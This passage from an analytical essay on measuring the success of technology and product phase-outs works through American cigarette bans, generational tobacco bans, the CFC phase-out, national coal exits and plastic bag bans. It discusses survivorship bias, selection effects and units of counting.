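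The size of the cut matters because a phase-out has to end a use or cut it sharply. In their 2025 study, Trencher and colleagues score a policy's ambition, giving a full point for complete elimination, half a point for a cut of 50 to 99 per cent, and nothing for a smaller or unspecified cut. Their scale can be used to set the minimum for a sharp cut at 50 per cent. That minimum is somewhat arbitrary, but it is better than deciding case by case when the outcomes are already known.

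### The American cigarette bans

Fifteen American states banned cigarettes between 1893 and 1921. Tate's *Antismoking Movement Before 1950* lists the sixteen laws, two of them passed by Washington. The laws prohibited sale, manufacture, possession or use, depending on the state.

| State | Ban passed | Ban ended |
|---|---|---|
| Washington | 1893 | 1895 |
| North Dakota | 1895 | 1925, when the state began to tax cigarettes |
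| Iowa | 1896 | 1921, when the state began to tax cigarettes |
| Tennessee | 1897 | 1919 |
| Oklahoma | 1901 | 1919 |
| Indiana | 1905 | 1909 |
| Wisconsin | 1905 | 1915 |
| Washington, second ban | 1907 | 1911 |
| Arkansas | 1907 | 1921 |
| Illinois | 1907 | Ruled unconstitutional after six months |
| Nebraska | 1909 | 1919 |
| Kansas | 1909 | 1927, when the state began to tax cigarettes |
| Minnesota | 1909 | 1913 |
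| South Dakota | 1909 | 1917 |
| Idaho | 1921 | 1921, in the same legislative session |
| Utah | 1921 | 1923 |

The campaigners thought cigarettes were unhealthy, but they worried more that boys who smoked would go on to alcohol, other drugs and crime. Their movement collapsed after the United States entered the First World War in 1917. Congress put cigarettes in soldiers' rations, and groups that had opposed smoking, including the Salvation Army, helped to hand them out. Veterans' organisations later told legislators that the bans were unpatriotic. Tobacco companies also lobbied for repeal, but Tate gives more weight to the states' need for revenue. National prohibition had ended their income from taxing and licensing alcohol, and many turned to cigarettes to replace it.

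The war and the lost taxes cannot explain every repeal. Washington had repealed both of its bans by 1911, and Indiana, Minnesota and Wisconsin had repealed theirs by 1915. Weak enforcement may have contributed. Iowa's law covered sale and manufacture but not possession, and according to The Gazette, an Iowa newspaper, some authorities were unable or unwilling to enforce it, yet it lasted 25 years. Half of the sixteen bans lasted ten years or more, so an observer in 1916 could have pointed to several that looked permanent.

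It is debatable whether these laws were phase-outs. Machine-made cigarettes had begun to spread only in the 1880s, and most Americans who used tobacco still chewed it or smoked pipes and cigars. A ban on a product that few people use is close to restraint. Alston, Dupre and Nonnenmacher (2000), in *Social Reformers and Regulation*, found that reformers got bans passed where few voters smoked or where the state had no cigarette industry with jobs to lose. Calling the laws phase-outs would be too generous for some states, but shops were already selling cigarettes and people were already smoking them, so on balance I include the laws on the list.

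The finding by Alston and colleagues also limits what the repeals can prove. Legislators passed the bans where a ban was easiest, and they all still ended. Nobody knows how a ban would have fared in a state with many smokers, because no such state passed one.

### Bans since 2004

Bhutan banned the sale of tobacco in December 2004, but people could still import small amounts for personal use if they paid tax. A 2010 law added prison terms for selling and smuggling, and parliament softened the penalties in 2012 after courts had jailed people over small quantities. In August 2020 the government allowed sales again because it feared that smugglers crossing from India would bring in Covid-19. Parliament made the change permanent in 2021. *Maldives Tobacco Tax Cut Sparks Debate on Balancing Taxation and Enforcement* (ANI, 2026) also attributes Bhutan's retreat to smuggling.

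New Zealand's parliament passed the first national generational ban on tobacco sales in December 2022. From 2027, the law would have barred shops from selling tobacco to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009. It would also have cut the number of tobacco retailers from about 6,000 to 600 and removed most of the nicotine from cigarettes. After the October 2023 election, a new coalition agreed to repeal all three measures, and parliament did so in February 2024, before any took effect. Ministers said the measures would feed a black market, and the finance minister said the tobacco tax revenue preserved by the repeal would help pay for tax cuts.

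Since November 2025, the Maldives has banned tobacco for everyone born on or after 1 January 2007. The ban is still law, but Hameed (2026), in *A WHO rate, unseen studies and a U-turn*, reports that parliament halved the import duty on each cigarette in July 2026, about 20 months after more than doubling it. Legal imports had fallen by 77.5 per cent in 2025, but a former deputy speaker, presenting a parliamentary committee's findings, said that smuggled cigarettes now outnumbered legal ones. The president denied that the government was reversing course. To support the cut, ministers cited studies and a recommendation from the World Health Organization (WHO), but had published none of them.

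The United Kingdom passed its own generational ban in April 2026 (Partridge, *Tobacco & Vapes Bill receives Royal Assent*, 2026). Shops may not sell tobacco to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009, even once that person turns 18, and adults may not buy it for them (NHS, *What is the new law on tobacco*, 2024, updated November 2026). This rule starts on 1 January 2027, so as of December 2026 the ban is law but has not yet stopped any sales.

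### Four places to start counting

A count of attempts could start at the campaign, the pledge, the passing of a law or the day the law takes effect. Campaigns are the hardest to count. Tate writes that at least 22 states and territories considered cigarette bans in addition to the fifteen that passed them, for a total of at least 37. McDaniel and Malone (2020), in *Tobacco industry and public health responses to state and local efforts*, give 16 states with bans and 17 others that considered them, for a total of 33. Alston and colleagues say that 35 states considered a ban, which must include the fifteen that passed one, since the country had at most 48 states.

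McDaniel and Malone searched tobacco companies' internal documents, news reports and government records, and found 22 American proposals to end cigarette or tobacco sales between 1969 and 2020. The proposals varied in seriousness. In Westminster, Massachusetts, the board of health spent eight months on its proposal in 2014, and police had to escort its members from a public hearing. In Worcester, in the same state, the petitioner was the mayor's ten-year-old son. Public health groups usually opposed the proposals until 2019, arguing that nobody had shown that sales bans reduce smoking.

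Only two of the 22 became law. Beverly Hills, California, voted in 2019 to end most tobacco sales from January 2021, with exemptions for hotels and three cigar lounges. Nearby Manhattan Beach followed in 2020.

Pledges are easier to identify than campaigns, but they take little commitment to make. In 1903 the Canadian parliament passed a resolution in favour of prohibiting the manufacture, import and sale of cigarettes, but no ban followed. A vote can be just as inconclusive. In 1998 Utah's lower house voted 45 to 11 to ban tobacco sales through an amendment to another bill, then dropped the ban within hours.

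The table applies each threshold to the cases in this section, including Sri Lanka, where the tobacco authority has proposed a generational ban but the government has not enacted one (Daily FT, *Will the tobacco ban backfire?*, 2026). In the last column, the two Californian bans count as successes.

| Counting starts at | Cases | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| A campaign or proposal | At least 66 | 3% |
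| A formal pledge | 23 | 9% |
| A law passed | 22 | 9% |
| A law in force | 19 | 11% |

The last threshold, which counts only laws in force, brings back survivorship bias, even though it looks the most rigorous. It leaves out a law that parliament repeals before it takes effect, which removes the law from the record because it failed. Three countries have passed national generational bans, and New Zealand has since repealed its ban. If only bans in force counted, the Maldives would be the single case and there would be no repeals.

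Campaigns have the opposite problem. A list of them would include the ten-year-old's petition, and it could never be complete, because nobody records every proposal a councillor makes. But campaigns matter to anyone who wants to know how often public concern leads to reversal. Suppose that 40 per cent of campaigns produce a law and 10 per cent of those laws succeed. Then only 4 per cent of campaigns succeed, and a campaigner who quotes the 10 per cent figure has left out the campaigns that never produced a law.

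The passing of a law is the best starting point because it leaves a dated public record, shows that an authority was willing to act, and comes before anyone can know the outcome. An attempt therefore begins when an authority makes a final, binding decision to end the use or sale of an existing product in its territory, or to cut it by at least half, even if the decision never takes effect. A second ban after a repeal is a new attempt, so Washington has two. Bhutan's changes to its penalties are part of one continuous attempt. A law that a court later strikes down, as in Illinois, still counts, because leaving it out would again remove a case for having failed. When a company withdraws its own product, the attempt begins with an order from someone who has the power to enforce it.

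### Treaties and control programmes

This definition excludes most of what governments do about tobacco. The WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, in force since 2005, has more than 180 parties. Its objective is to "reduce continually and substantially" tobacco use and exposure to smoke, but it does not require any country to end sales.

National programmes usually follow the same approach. WHO (2025) grades Cambodia, which ratified the treaty in 2005, on monitoring, smoke-free places, help with quitting, health warnings, media campaigns, advertising bans and taxes, but not on whether it bans sales. Cambodia has smoke-free laws for restaurants, schools and offices, and 19.1 per cent of its adults still used tobacco in 2023. Cambodia never decided to phase tobacco out, so this should not be counted as a failed phase-out. A programme would count as an attempt only if a binding decision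 required tobacco use to fall by at least half.

Whether global tobacco control counts as a success depends on its aim. WHO estimates published in October 2025 put the share of people aged 15 and over who use tobacco at 26.2 per cent in 2010 and 19.5 per cent in 2024. That fall of about a quarter looks like a success if the aim is the treaty's, a substantial reduction. Governments had also set a voluntary target of a 30 per cent cut between 2010 and 2025, which WHO expected them to miss narrowly, with a cut of 27 per cent. Because the population grew, the number of users fell by only about 9 per cent after 2010, and some 1.2 billion people still used tobacco in 2024, which would be an obvious failure if the aim had been to end tobacco use.

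The British figures can also be read both ways. Clearing the Air's *UK smoking falls below one in 10* reports official estimates that 9.8 per cent of adults smoked in 2025. That rate is low by historical standards, and Britain reached it before its generational ban began, through measures that mostly do not count as attempts. A list of attempts can therefore miss a large decline in use.

### The tobacco count

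Under the chosen definition, the cases here total 22 attempts, coincidentally the same as the number of proposals McDaniel and Malone found.

| Authority | Attempts | Repealed or struck down | Possible successes | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American states, 1893–1921 | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Beverly Hills and Manhattan Beach | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Bhutan | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| New Zealand | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
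| Maldives | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **22** | **18** | **2** | **2** |

The Californian bans are only possible successes. If the aim was to end most sales within each city, they probably achieved it, but a smoker in Beverly Hills can still buy cigarettes in Los Angeles.

The count is also incomplete. Several Massachusetts towns, starting with Brookline, have passed generational bans since 2020, and including them would add open cases. Going further back would add failures. American Heritage describes a 1630s ban on tobacco sales in the Massachusetts colony, which people generally ignored and the colony soon repealed.

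The 18 failures are not independent evidence, because 16 of them came from one country and one reform movement, and many of those ended for the same reasons within a few years of each other. Of the six attempts since 2000, two ended in repeal, two may have succeeded and two are unresolved. Six attempts are too few to support any general success rate for tobacco bans today.

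## What counts as success: coal and CFCs

Like the tobacco ban in Beverly Hills, a coal phase-out can succeed in one country while use continues elsewhere. On 30 September 2024, Britain closed Ratcliffe-on-Soar, its last coal-fired power station, 142 years after the first one opened in London. The world used more coal that year than in any year before. Britain's phase-out is therefore a success if we count power stations or countries, but not if we count tonnes of coal used worldwide.

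An attempt counts as a success if it reaches its own stated aim. The British government's attempt to end coal-fired electricity in Britain succeeded by this measure. But people who cite phase-outs usually want to know whether societies can get rid of a technology, which depends on whether use fell overall. It is therefore also useful to compare how much the world uses now with how much it used when the effort began. Over those periods, world use of CFCs fell and world use of coal rose.

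### How the world stopped making CFCs

Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. The gases drift up into the stratosphere, where their chlorine destroys the ozone that absorbs most of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. The Montreal Protocol, which governments signed in 1987, at first required richer countries only to halve their CFC use by the late 1990s. Governments agreed in 1990 to end CFC use altogether, and in 1992 they brought the deadline forward. The resulting schedule gave developing countries 14 years longer than richer ones.

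| From | Richer countries | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | No more than in 1986 | |
| 1994 | 75% cut | |
| 1996 | Complete end | |
| 1999 | | No more than the 1995–1997 average |
| 2005 | | 50% cut |
| 2007 | | 85% cut |
| 2010 | | Complete end |

Countries used roughly a million tonnes of CFCs in 1986. By 2010, reported production for uses that release the gases into the air had ended worldwide (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018, *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*). There were small exemptions, for example for asthma inhalers.

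Emissions fell more slowly than production because old refrigerators and foam kept leaking CFCs. In 2008, existing products still held about 1.4 million tonnes of CFC-11, one of the three most abundant CFCs. Montzka and colleagues estimate that annual CFC-11 emissions peaked at about 350,000 tonnes in the late 1980s and averaged 54,000 tonnes between 2002 and 2012, a fall of 85 per cent. Production is a better measure of whether an industry has stopped than emissions, which better reflect the damage it still causes.

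The ozone layer itself is recovering even more slowly. According to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025), ozone is expected to return to 1980 levels by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. Weather caused a greater loss of ozone in 2026, but the American agency NOAA (2026) considers the long-term recovery still on track. Anyone who defines success as a repaired ozone layer would have to wait about another 40 years to judge the case.

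The starting date is also debatable. IGSD's *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (2025) charts the effect of the treaty and that of the warning and call for a boycott that the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland issued in 1974. The choice hardly matters for CFCs, because production is close to zero compared with either year.

Whether the CFC phase-out counts as reversing a technology depends on how broadly the technology is defined. People kept their refrigerators and spray cans. Manufacturers switched to other methods and other gases, including hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do less harm to ozone, and hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not destroy it but warm the climate. These replacements then needed restrictions too. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) describes governments as still completing the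 phase-out of HCFCs while they cut back HFCs. The record therefore shows that the world can remove an ingredient when a substitute provides the same service, but it is much weaker evidence that people will give up the service itself.

### The unreported CFC-11

Scientists can check the phase-out without relying on what governments report, because CFCs stay in the air for decades. In the model that Montzka and colleagues used, CFC-11 has an average lifetime of 57.5 years, so with no new emissions its concentration would fall by about 1.7 per cent a year (1 divided by 57.5). Between 2002 and 2012 it fell by only 0.85 per cent a year, so emissions were replacing about half of what the atmosphere destroyed. Between 2015 and 2017 it fell by only 0.4 per cent a year, even though reported production had been close to zero since 2006.

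Two other measurements pointed to a new source in the Northern Hemisphere. The difference between northern and southern concentrations grew by 50 per cent. In autumn air samples from the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii, higher levels of CFC-11 began to coincide with higher levels of industrial gases that come largely from eastern Asia. Montzka and colleagues estimated that global emissions had risen to 67,000 tonnes a year in 2014–2016, about 25 per cent above the average for 2002–2012. Changes in the circulation of the stratosphere could account for as much as half of that increase, but the team's simulations could not reproduce the measurements without some rise in emissions.

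The gas probably wasn't coming from old products. Demolishing buildings releases CFC-11 from insulation, but this should happen first in the developed countries that used most of the gas in the 1970s, and American emissions had fallen. Old products would also have had to be leaking twice as fast as 15 years earlier. The most likely explanation was unreported new production, in breach of the treaty.

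*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) traced much of the global increase to eastern China. After 2012, monitoring stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan recorded larger spikes of CFC-11 when polluted air passed over them. The researchers used weather data to simulate the plumes' paths, as they explain in Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*, and located the source mainly in and around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. That was 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase, according to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*, and the origin of the rest remained uncertain.

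Air samples could not show which industry was responsible. The University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions* mentions earlier reports by the Environmental Investigation Agency and the New York Times that Chinese foam manufacturers were using the banned gas. It adds that the Chinese authorities had found and closed some illegal production facilities.

The emissions then fell. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals* (2021) puts eastern China's emissions at 5,000 tonnes in 2019, below their level before the rise began. A UN-backed scientific panel later found a significant decline since 2018, according to Axios' *UN report* (2023). Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China*, found evidence that the phase-out of CFC-12, another of the main CFCs, had worked.

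Even in 2014–2016, global CFC-11 emissions were 81 per cent below their peak. The illegal production seriously breached the treaty and delayed the recovery of the ozone layer, but it undid only a small part of the phase-out. It also showed that official figures are a weak measure of success, since reported production gave no sign of the breach. WMO's *Expanding the Watch* calls the discovery a wake-up call that made monitoring a priority.

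The Montreal Protocol allows some emissions. It exempts ozone-depleting substances that factories use up in making other chemicals, on the assumption that only about 0.5 per cent would escape and that this kind of production would decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) found that these emissions are large enough to be delaying the recovery of the ozone layer.

### National exits from coal

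Britain's government announced its coal phase-out in 2015, and by 2019 another 14 European countries had followed with commitments to end coal power by 2030, according to *Coal transitions—part 1* (Diluiso, Walk and colleagues, 2021). In 2017, Britain and Canada launched the Powering Past Coal Alliance, whose members promise to phase out existing coal power unless it captures its carbon emissions. *Prospects for powering past coal* (Jewell, Vinichenko and colleagues, 2019) lists the members' target dates. Six countries' dates fell before the end of 2025, and the table compares those dates with what happened.

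| Country | Target date as of 2019 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| France | 2021 | Missed, and moved to 2027 |
| Austria | 2022 | Ended coal power in 2020 |
| Sweden | 2022 | Ended coal power in 2020 |
| United Kingdom | 2025 | Ended coal power in 2024 |
| Ireland | 2025 | Ended coal power in 2025 |
| Italy | 2025 | Missed, with plants in Sardinia still in use |

Four of the six met their deadlines. Portugal finished in 2021, ahead of its 2030 deadline. Belgium had stopped in 2016, before the alliance existed, although Jewell and colleagues note that international statistics still showed a little coal in its electricity supply a year later. Several countries, including France, Finland, the Netherlands and Germany, went beyond a pledge, which is not binding on its own, and wrote their plans into law.

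Some coal plants have stayed open past their closing dates or reopened after them. France shut its plant at Saint-Avold in March 2022 and reopened it the next winter, during the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In the United States, the J. H. Campbell plant in Michigan was due to close on 31 May 2025, but eight days earlier the federal Department of Energy ordered it to stay available, and later renewed the order. In December 2025 the department issued a similar order for the Centralia plant in Washington, overriding a 2011 state law just before its deadline for the plant to stop burning coal that month.

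### World demand for coal

World coal demand reached 8.84 billion tonnes in 2025, narrowly above the record set in 2024, according to the International Energy Agency's *Coal Mid-Year Update 2026* (2026). The agency had previously forecast a fall in 2026 but now expects demand to rise another 1.2 per cent, to 8.94 billion tonnes. War in the Middle East has made natural gas more expensive, so some power companies have switched to coal, and an unusually strong El Niño has increased the need for cooling and reduced hydropower.

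China accounts for more than 56 per cent of world coal demand. The European Union will use about 276 million tonnes in 2026, or 3 per cent of the total. If it stopped using coal and no other country used more, world demand would fall only to roughly its 2023 level. American demand rose by more than 9.5 per cent in 2025. The IEA expects it to fall by 7 per cent in 2026 but to stay above its 2024 level, partly because emergency orders and postponed retirements have kept plants running.

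Applying the yardstick to coal requires a figure for demand when the effort began. The IEA's *Coal Mid-Year Update 2025* (2025) gives demand of 8.79 billion tonnes in 2024 and the growth rate for each year since 2020, which imply about 7.5 billion tonnes in 2020. Diluiso and colleagues cite an estimate that demand fell by 5 per cent that year, the first of the Covid-19 pandemic, so the 2019 level was about 7.9 billion. They also report that global coal growth had levelled off between 2010 and 2019, so it makes little difference whether the count starts with Britain's announcement in 2015 or the launch of the alliance in 2017.

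| Measure | When the effort began | Latest figure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported CFC production | About 1 million tonnes (1986) | Close to zero | Almost −100% |
| CFC-11 emissions | About 350,000 tonnes (late 1980s) | 67,000 tonnes (2014–2016, before the later decline) | −81% |
| World coal demand | About 7.9 billion tonnes (2010s) | 8.84 billion tonnes (2025) | About +12% |

Coal use may still start to fall. In 2025, coal-fired electricity generation fell in both China and India, the first time in 50 years that both had declined in the same year. The IEA thinks world coal demand could fall by 0.4 per cent in 2027 if tensions in the Middle East ease. Industrial Info Resources' *IEA* summarises the agency's longer outlook as a peak before 2030 followed by a gradual decline. A researcher who ended a study in 2026 would therefore record a rise in coal use that might look temporary ten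 years later.

### Choosing the unit

No authority has ever made a binding decision to end coal use worldwide, so the last row of the table does not show a failed global attempt to give up coal. At the Glasgow climate conference in 2021, governments agreed to work towards a "phasedown" of coal power, without a date or an amount. Under the rule adopted for tobacco, this agreement does not count as an attempt, just as the WHO treaty did not. Individual countries have attempted to give up coal, and several have succeeded.

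Success should therefore be measured in the territory that the deciding authority controls. Britain set out to end coal power within Britain, and it succeeded there. The Montreal Protocol covered nearly every country, so it has to be judged by worldwide CFC use. Researchers can also report a technology's world use, so that readers don't mistake a national success for a worldwide one. An accurate list of reversed technologies would include "Britain ended coal power" rather than just "coal".

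The activity needs to be defined just as carefully. Britain ended coal power, but its steelmakers still used coal in 2024. Power stations accounted for about two-thirds of world coal demand in 2025, and the rest went largely to steel, cement and chemicals, where coal is often harder to replace. Counting plants can mislead in either direction. A count of closed power stations would miss Drax, once Britain's largest coal plant, which is still open but burns wood pellets.

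The choice of unit also determines how much each case counts in a success rate. Suppose a sample contains the Montreal Protocol and ten national attempts to end coal power, four of which succeeded. If the treaty counts as one attempt, 5 of 11 succeeded, or 45 per cent. If each of its roughly 197 member countries counts separately, the figure is 201 of 207, or 97 per cent. The second count treats each country as a separate test, even though they all acted under one treaty, with the same substitutes and a common fund to help poorer members. Treating the American cigarette bans as independent failures would be the same mistake, but it would bias the success rate downward.

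### How use moves abroad

When one country stops using coal, other countries may use more, an effect economists call leakage. If a large buyer stops buying coal, the world price falls and other buyers can afford more. A country that closes its coal plants may also import electricity from a neighbour that burns coal, or import steel and cement that it used to make at home. Mining companies that lose domestic customers can look for new ones overseas.

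Researchers express leakage as a share of the original cut:

leakage rate = extra use abroad caused by the exit / reduction in use at home

If a country stops using 50 million tonnes of coal a year and other countries use 15 million more as a result, the leakage rate is 30 per cent and world use falls by 35 million tonnes. If the leakage rate were 100 per cent, the country would still have given up coal, but world use would not fall.

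The word "caused" makes the formula difficult to apply. The IEA's *Global coal demand to remain on a plateau in 2025 and 2026* (2025) reports that growth in China, India, Indonesia and other emerging economies more than offset the declines in advanced economies in 2024. These totals don't show that the declines caused the growth, most of which would probably have happened anyway. Jewell and colleagues found that electricity demand rose by 116 per cent in China and 90 per cent in India between 2006 and 2016, before the alliance existed. In 2019, members' plants made up 4.4 per cent of the world's coal capacity. Even if every tonne of coal they gave up had been burned abroad instead, it could account for only a small part of the growth in world demand since 2020.

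Switching from domestic to foreign supplies can also make an exit from coal look larger than it was. Some of the countries that Diluiso and colleagues include produced less coal and imported it instead. In a history of mine closures, those countries would appear to have moved away from coal.

The Montreal Protocol was designed to limit this kind of movement. Members could not trade CFCs with countries outside the treaty, which gave those countries a reason to join. A fund paid for by richer members helped developing countries switch. Production still shifted for a time, because factories in developing countries could legally continue after 1996, and China became the largest producer. The deadline for those factories came in 2010. National coal exits set no such later deadline for other countries.

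### Which countries try

Even a complete list of attempted phase-outs, including every failure, can mislead people about what would happen if other governments tried. Governments that expect a phase-out to be easy are more likely to attempt one. This selection into attempting happens before there is any outcome, so it is a separate problem from survivorship bias.

The Powering Past Coal Alliance is an unusually clear example. When Jewell and colleagues studied it, 30 countries and 22 states, provinces and other subnational governments had joined. Fifteen of the countries, including Fiji, Switzerland and Costa Rica, had no operating coal plants, and Belgium had already completed its phase-out. Mexico had plants but had set no date for closing them. The other 13 countries had promised to close working coal plants by a given year.

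Jewell and colleagues estimated how much those promises would change. They assumed that without a pledge each plant would run until the average age at which that country's plants had closed since 2000, and counted only the closures that a pledge brought forward. British plants would be 53 years old on average by 2025, but the country's plants had typically closed at 44, so the pledge changed little for most owners. The Netherlands was the exception. It promised to shut plants at an average age of 21, including three that had opened in 2015.

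In total, the pledges would retire 2 per cent of the world's coal capacity early and prevent 1.6 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions by 2050. Existing coal plants worldwide would emit about 150 times as much over their remaining lives. The estimate ranges from 0.5 to 2.5 billion tonnes if plants would otherwise have run for between 30 and 50 years. If natural gas replaced the coal, the saving would be half as large. On any of these figures, the pledges look like a small sacrifice on a world scale.

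Jewell and colleagues compared 14 members with 55 other countries, all of which made at least 1 per cent of their electricity from coal. Members relied less on coal, mined less of it and imported more of what they used, so they had fewer mining jobs to lose. Their plants were older and their demand for electricity was barely growing.

| | Median age of coal plants | Growth in electricity demand, 2006–2016 |
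|---|---|---|
| Alliance members | 33 years | 1.5% (average) |
| China | 12 years | 116% |
| India | 14 years | 90% |
| Indonesia | 12 years | 87% |
| Vietnam | 8 years | 171% |

Members were also richer, and their governments scored higher on an index of transparency, accountability and freedom from corruption. When Jewell and colleagues tested 11 traits together, the best simple model of membership used only this index and the share of electricity from coal. Air pollution did not seem to drive membership, since people in member countries were exposed to less of it than people elsewhere. Low costs were not enough by themselves either. Some governments with old, uncompetitive coal industries chose to subsidise them, and Jewell and colleagues suggest that governments influenced by the industry are more likely to do so.

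Coal's share of British electricity fell from about 40 per cent in 2012 to 22 per cent in 2015, the year the government announced the phase-out. The announcement probably made the end of coal power certain and brought it closer, but the shift away from coal was already well under way.

Countries that will find it harder to give up coal have since joined the alliance. Among the 18 countries that produce over 90 per cent of the world's coal power, only Spain, Germany, Japan, the United States and Australia had more than a 5 per cent chance of membership in the model. Germany joined later in 2019, with a plan to end coal power by 2038 that included about €40 billion in aid to coal regions. The United States joined in 2023, and two years later a new administration was ordering coal plants to stay open. South Korea, whose chance in the model was below 5 per cent, joined in November 2025. The IEA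 expects Korean coal demand to rise by 6 per cent in 2026, because gas is expensive and several nuclear reactors were out of service. These countries will be a better test than the founders were, but it is too early to use their results.

### What volunteers show about everyone else

Suppose that 20 of 100 countries could give up coal cheaply and 80 could do so only at great expense. If they tried, 90 per cent of the first group and 20 per cent of the second would succeed. Sixteen countries in the first group try, but only four in the second. On average, 76 per cent of these 20 attempts succeed. If the other 80 countries then tried, only about 24 per cent would succeed, because 76 of them could give up coal only at great expense.

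The 76 per cent figure is correct for the countries that tried, but applying it to countries that had good reasons not to try is a mistake. This mistake can occur even if writers cited successes and failures equally often and no cases were lost or hidden.

A researcher who knew which group each country belonged to could calculate a success rate for each group and weight the two rates by how common each group is. But with only four expensive attempts, there is a 41 per cent chance that all of them fail, which would lead the researcher to conclude that success in such countries is impossible. Sometimes one group has no attempts at all, so there is no rate to weight. In 2019, no alliance member got as much of its electricity from coal as Germany, at 46 per cent, while China got 69 per cent. A researcher could not infer from the members' experience what would happen in a country like China without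 assuming how difficulty increases with dependence on coal.

Selection can also make the future look too bleak. Solar and wind power have become much cheaper since the first countries made their pledges, and countries that try later may learn from the early attempts. A country that would have failed in 2017 might succeed in 2030. The volunteers' results overstate what other countries could have achieved at the same time under the same conditions, but that doesn't mean the others can never follow.

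The CFC case avoids survivorship bias in one respect, because nearly every country joined the treaty, including those that found it difficult. But governments chose which substance to write a treaty about. A fairly small number of chemical companies made CFCs, and some stood to profit from selling the replacements. Near-universal success with CFCs is consistent with much lower success for products that are harder to replace.

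### Which coal declines get studied

Researchers introduce further selection when they decide what to study. Diluiso and colleagues searched for all the English-language research on past declines in coal. Their search returned 42,713 publications, which they ranked by relevance using a machine-learning program trained on their own decisions. They read 761 in full and kept 194. From these they extracted 278 case studies in 44 countries, from the end of the nineteenth century to 2021.

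Forty-eight per cent of the case studies concern Britain, the United States or Germany. All three have cut coal use greatly, so the attention is reasonable, but other large declines have received almost none.

| Country | What happened | Case studies found |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | Consumption fell 69% and production 86%, 1985–2019 | 2, neither national |
| Russia | Second-largest absolute fall in consumption | 2 |
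| Kazakhstan | Among the ten largest falls in production | 0 |
| Japan | Among the ten largest falls in production | 2 |
| South Korea | Large fall in production | 1 |
| Spain | Consumption fell 77% from its peak | 7 |

Coverage of poorer countries outside Europe is also thin, apart from a growing number of studies of Chinese cities. Diluiso and colleagues note that they probably exaggerate these gaps by including only work in English. *Historical precedents and feasibility of rapid coal and gas decline* (Vinichenko, Cherp and Jewell, 2021) assembles 147 episodes of fossil fuel decline from data on fuel use, which do not depend on what scholars write about.

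Adding the missing cases would change the lessons of the record without making it look more like failure, because they are mostly declines. In Ukraine and Russia, coal use collapsed along with much of the economy after the end of the Soviet Union, and few people would recommend economic collapse as a way to reduce coal use. Readers who know mainly the British and German cases may conclude that coal declines under wealthy governments that can compensate the losers. Such countries dominate the literature, much as the theory about labour repression that Geddes examined relied on fast-growing ones.

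Many of these declines were not phase-outs. Diluiso and colleagues found that most resulted from rising mining costs, cheaper alternatives or local concerns such as air pollution. The United States had the largest absolute fall in coal consumption of any country up to 2019 without setting a national date for ending it. Such a decline shows that coal use can fall, but it is little evidence of whether governments can reduce it when the market favors coal.

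The map cannot be used to calculate a success rate either, because it includes only publications that mention a fall in coal production or use. A study of a government that ordered a phase-out but saw coal use keep rising would have been excluded. Diluiso and colleagues had good reason for this rule, since they wanted to learn how declines happen. But it means that coal fell in all 278 of their cases, so the cases cannot be treated as a sample of attempts.

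## When the outcome is unknown: single-use plastics

Power companies announce when a coal plant closes, but few governments count the plastic bags that shops hand out, so the outcomes of many bag bans are unknown. Leaving these bans out of a success rate does not bias it if they worked as often as the evaluated bans, but makes it too high if they worked less often.

*Single-Use Plastics* (2018), a report by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), reviewed bans and levies on plastic bags and foam food containers around the world. Roughly 30 per cent of cases showed dramatic drops in bag use or pollution within a year, and 20 per cent showed little or no effect. UNEP had no information on the effects in the other 50 per cent.

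UNEP is inconsistent about what these percentages describe. The conclusions apply them to more than 140 national and local regulations that had come into force, but the chart refers to national measures in more than 60 countries. The executive summary gives the 30 per cent as a share of countries that have data, which would make it only 15 per cent of all countries. That wording is probably loose, because the three figures add up to 100 only if each is a share of all cases. UNEP's fact sheet for policymakers also presents them as shares of all cases.

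Among measures with known outcomes, there were 30 successes for every 20 failures, a success rate of 60 per cent. The true rate could be anywhere from 30 per cent, if every measure without data failed, to 80 per cent, if they all worked.

These figures illustrate missing outcomes well, but they are not a success rate for phase-outs. A large drop in the first year may exceed or fall short of a law's goal. Some of the levies were also not meant to end or halve bag use, so they would not count as attempts under the definition used for tobacco.

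### Why outcomes go missing

UNEP attributes the gaps to some measures being too new to judge and many countries monitoring theirs poorly. Of the 25 African countries with national bag bans, 58 per cent put them into effect between 2014 and 2017. Missing data on new bans would cause little bias if new bans worked about as well as old ones.

Poor monitoring is more worrying, because it may be more common where policies fail. UNEP attributes weak results mainly to a lack of enforcement and affordable alternatives. A government that cannot pay inspectors to visit shops probably cannot pay anyone to count bags either. Governments also have a reason to publicise good news. Bulgaria's environment ministry reported a drastic reduction in bag use, and Morocco's government declared that bags had virtually disappeared.

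On the other hand, a ban's failure can be easier to notice than its success. A reporter who visits one market can see that bags are still on sale, as they were in the Indian state of Karnataka after its 2016 ban. Showing that bag use has halved requires figures from before and after the ban.

Uneven evaluation distorts a success rate in the same way as uneven citation, and UNEP's results are consistent with bias in either direction. If 40 of 100 measures succeeded, and researchers evaluated 30 of those successes and 20 of the 60 failures, they would get exactly UNEP's figures. They would get the same figures if 70 measures succeeded and they evaluated 30 of those successes and 20 of the 30 failures.

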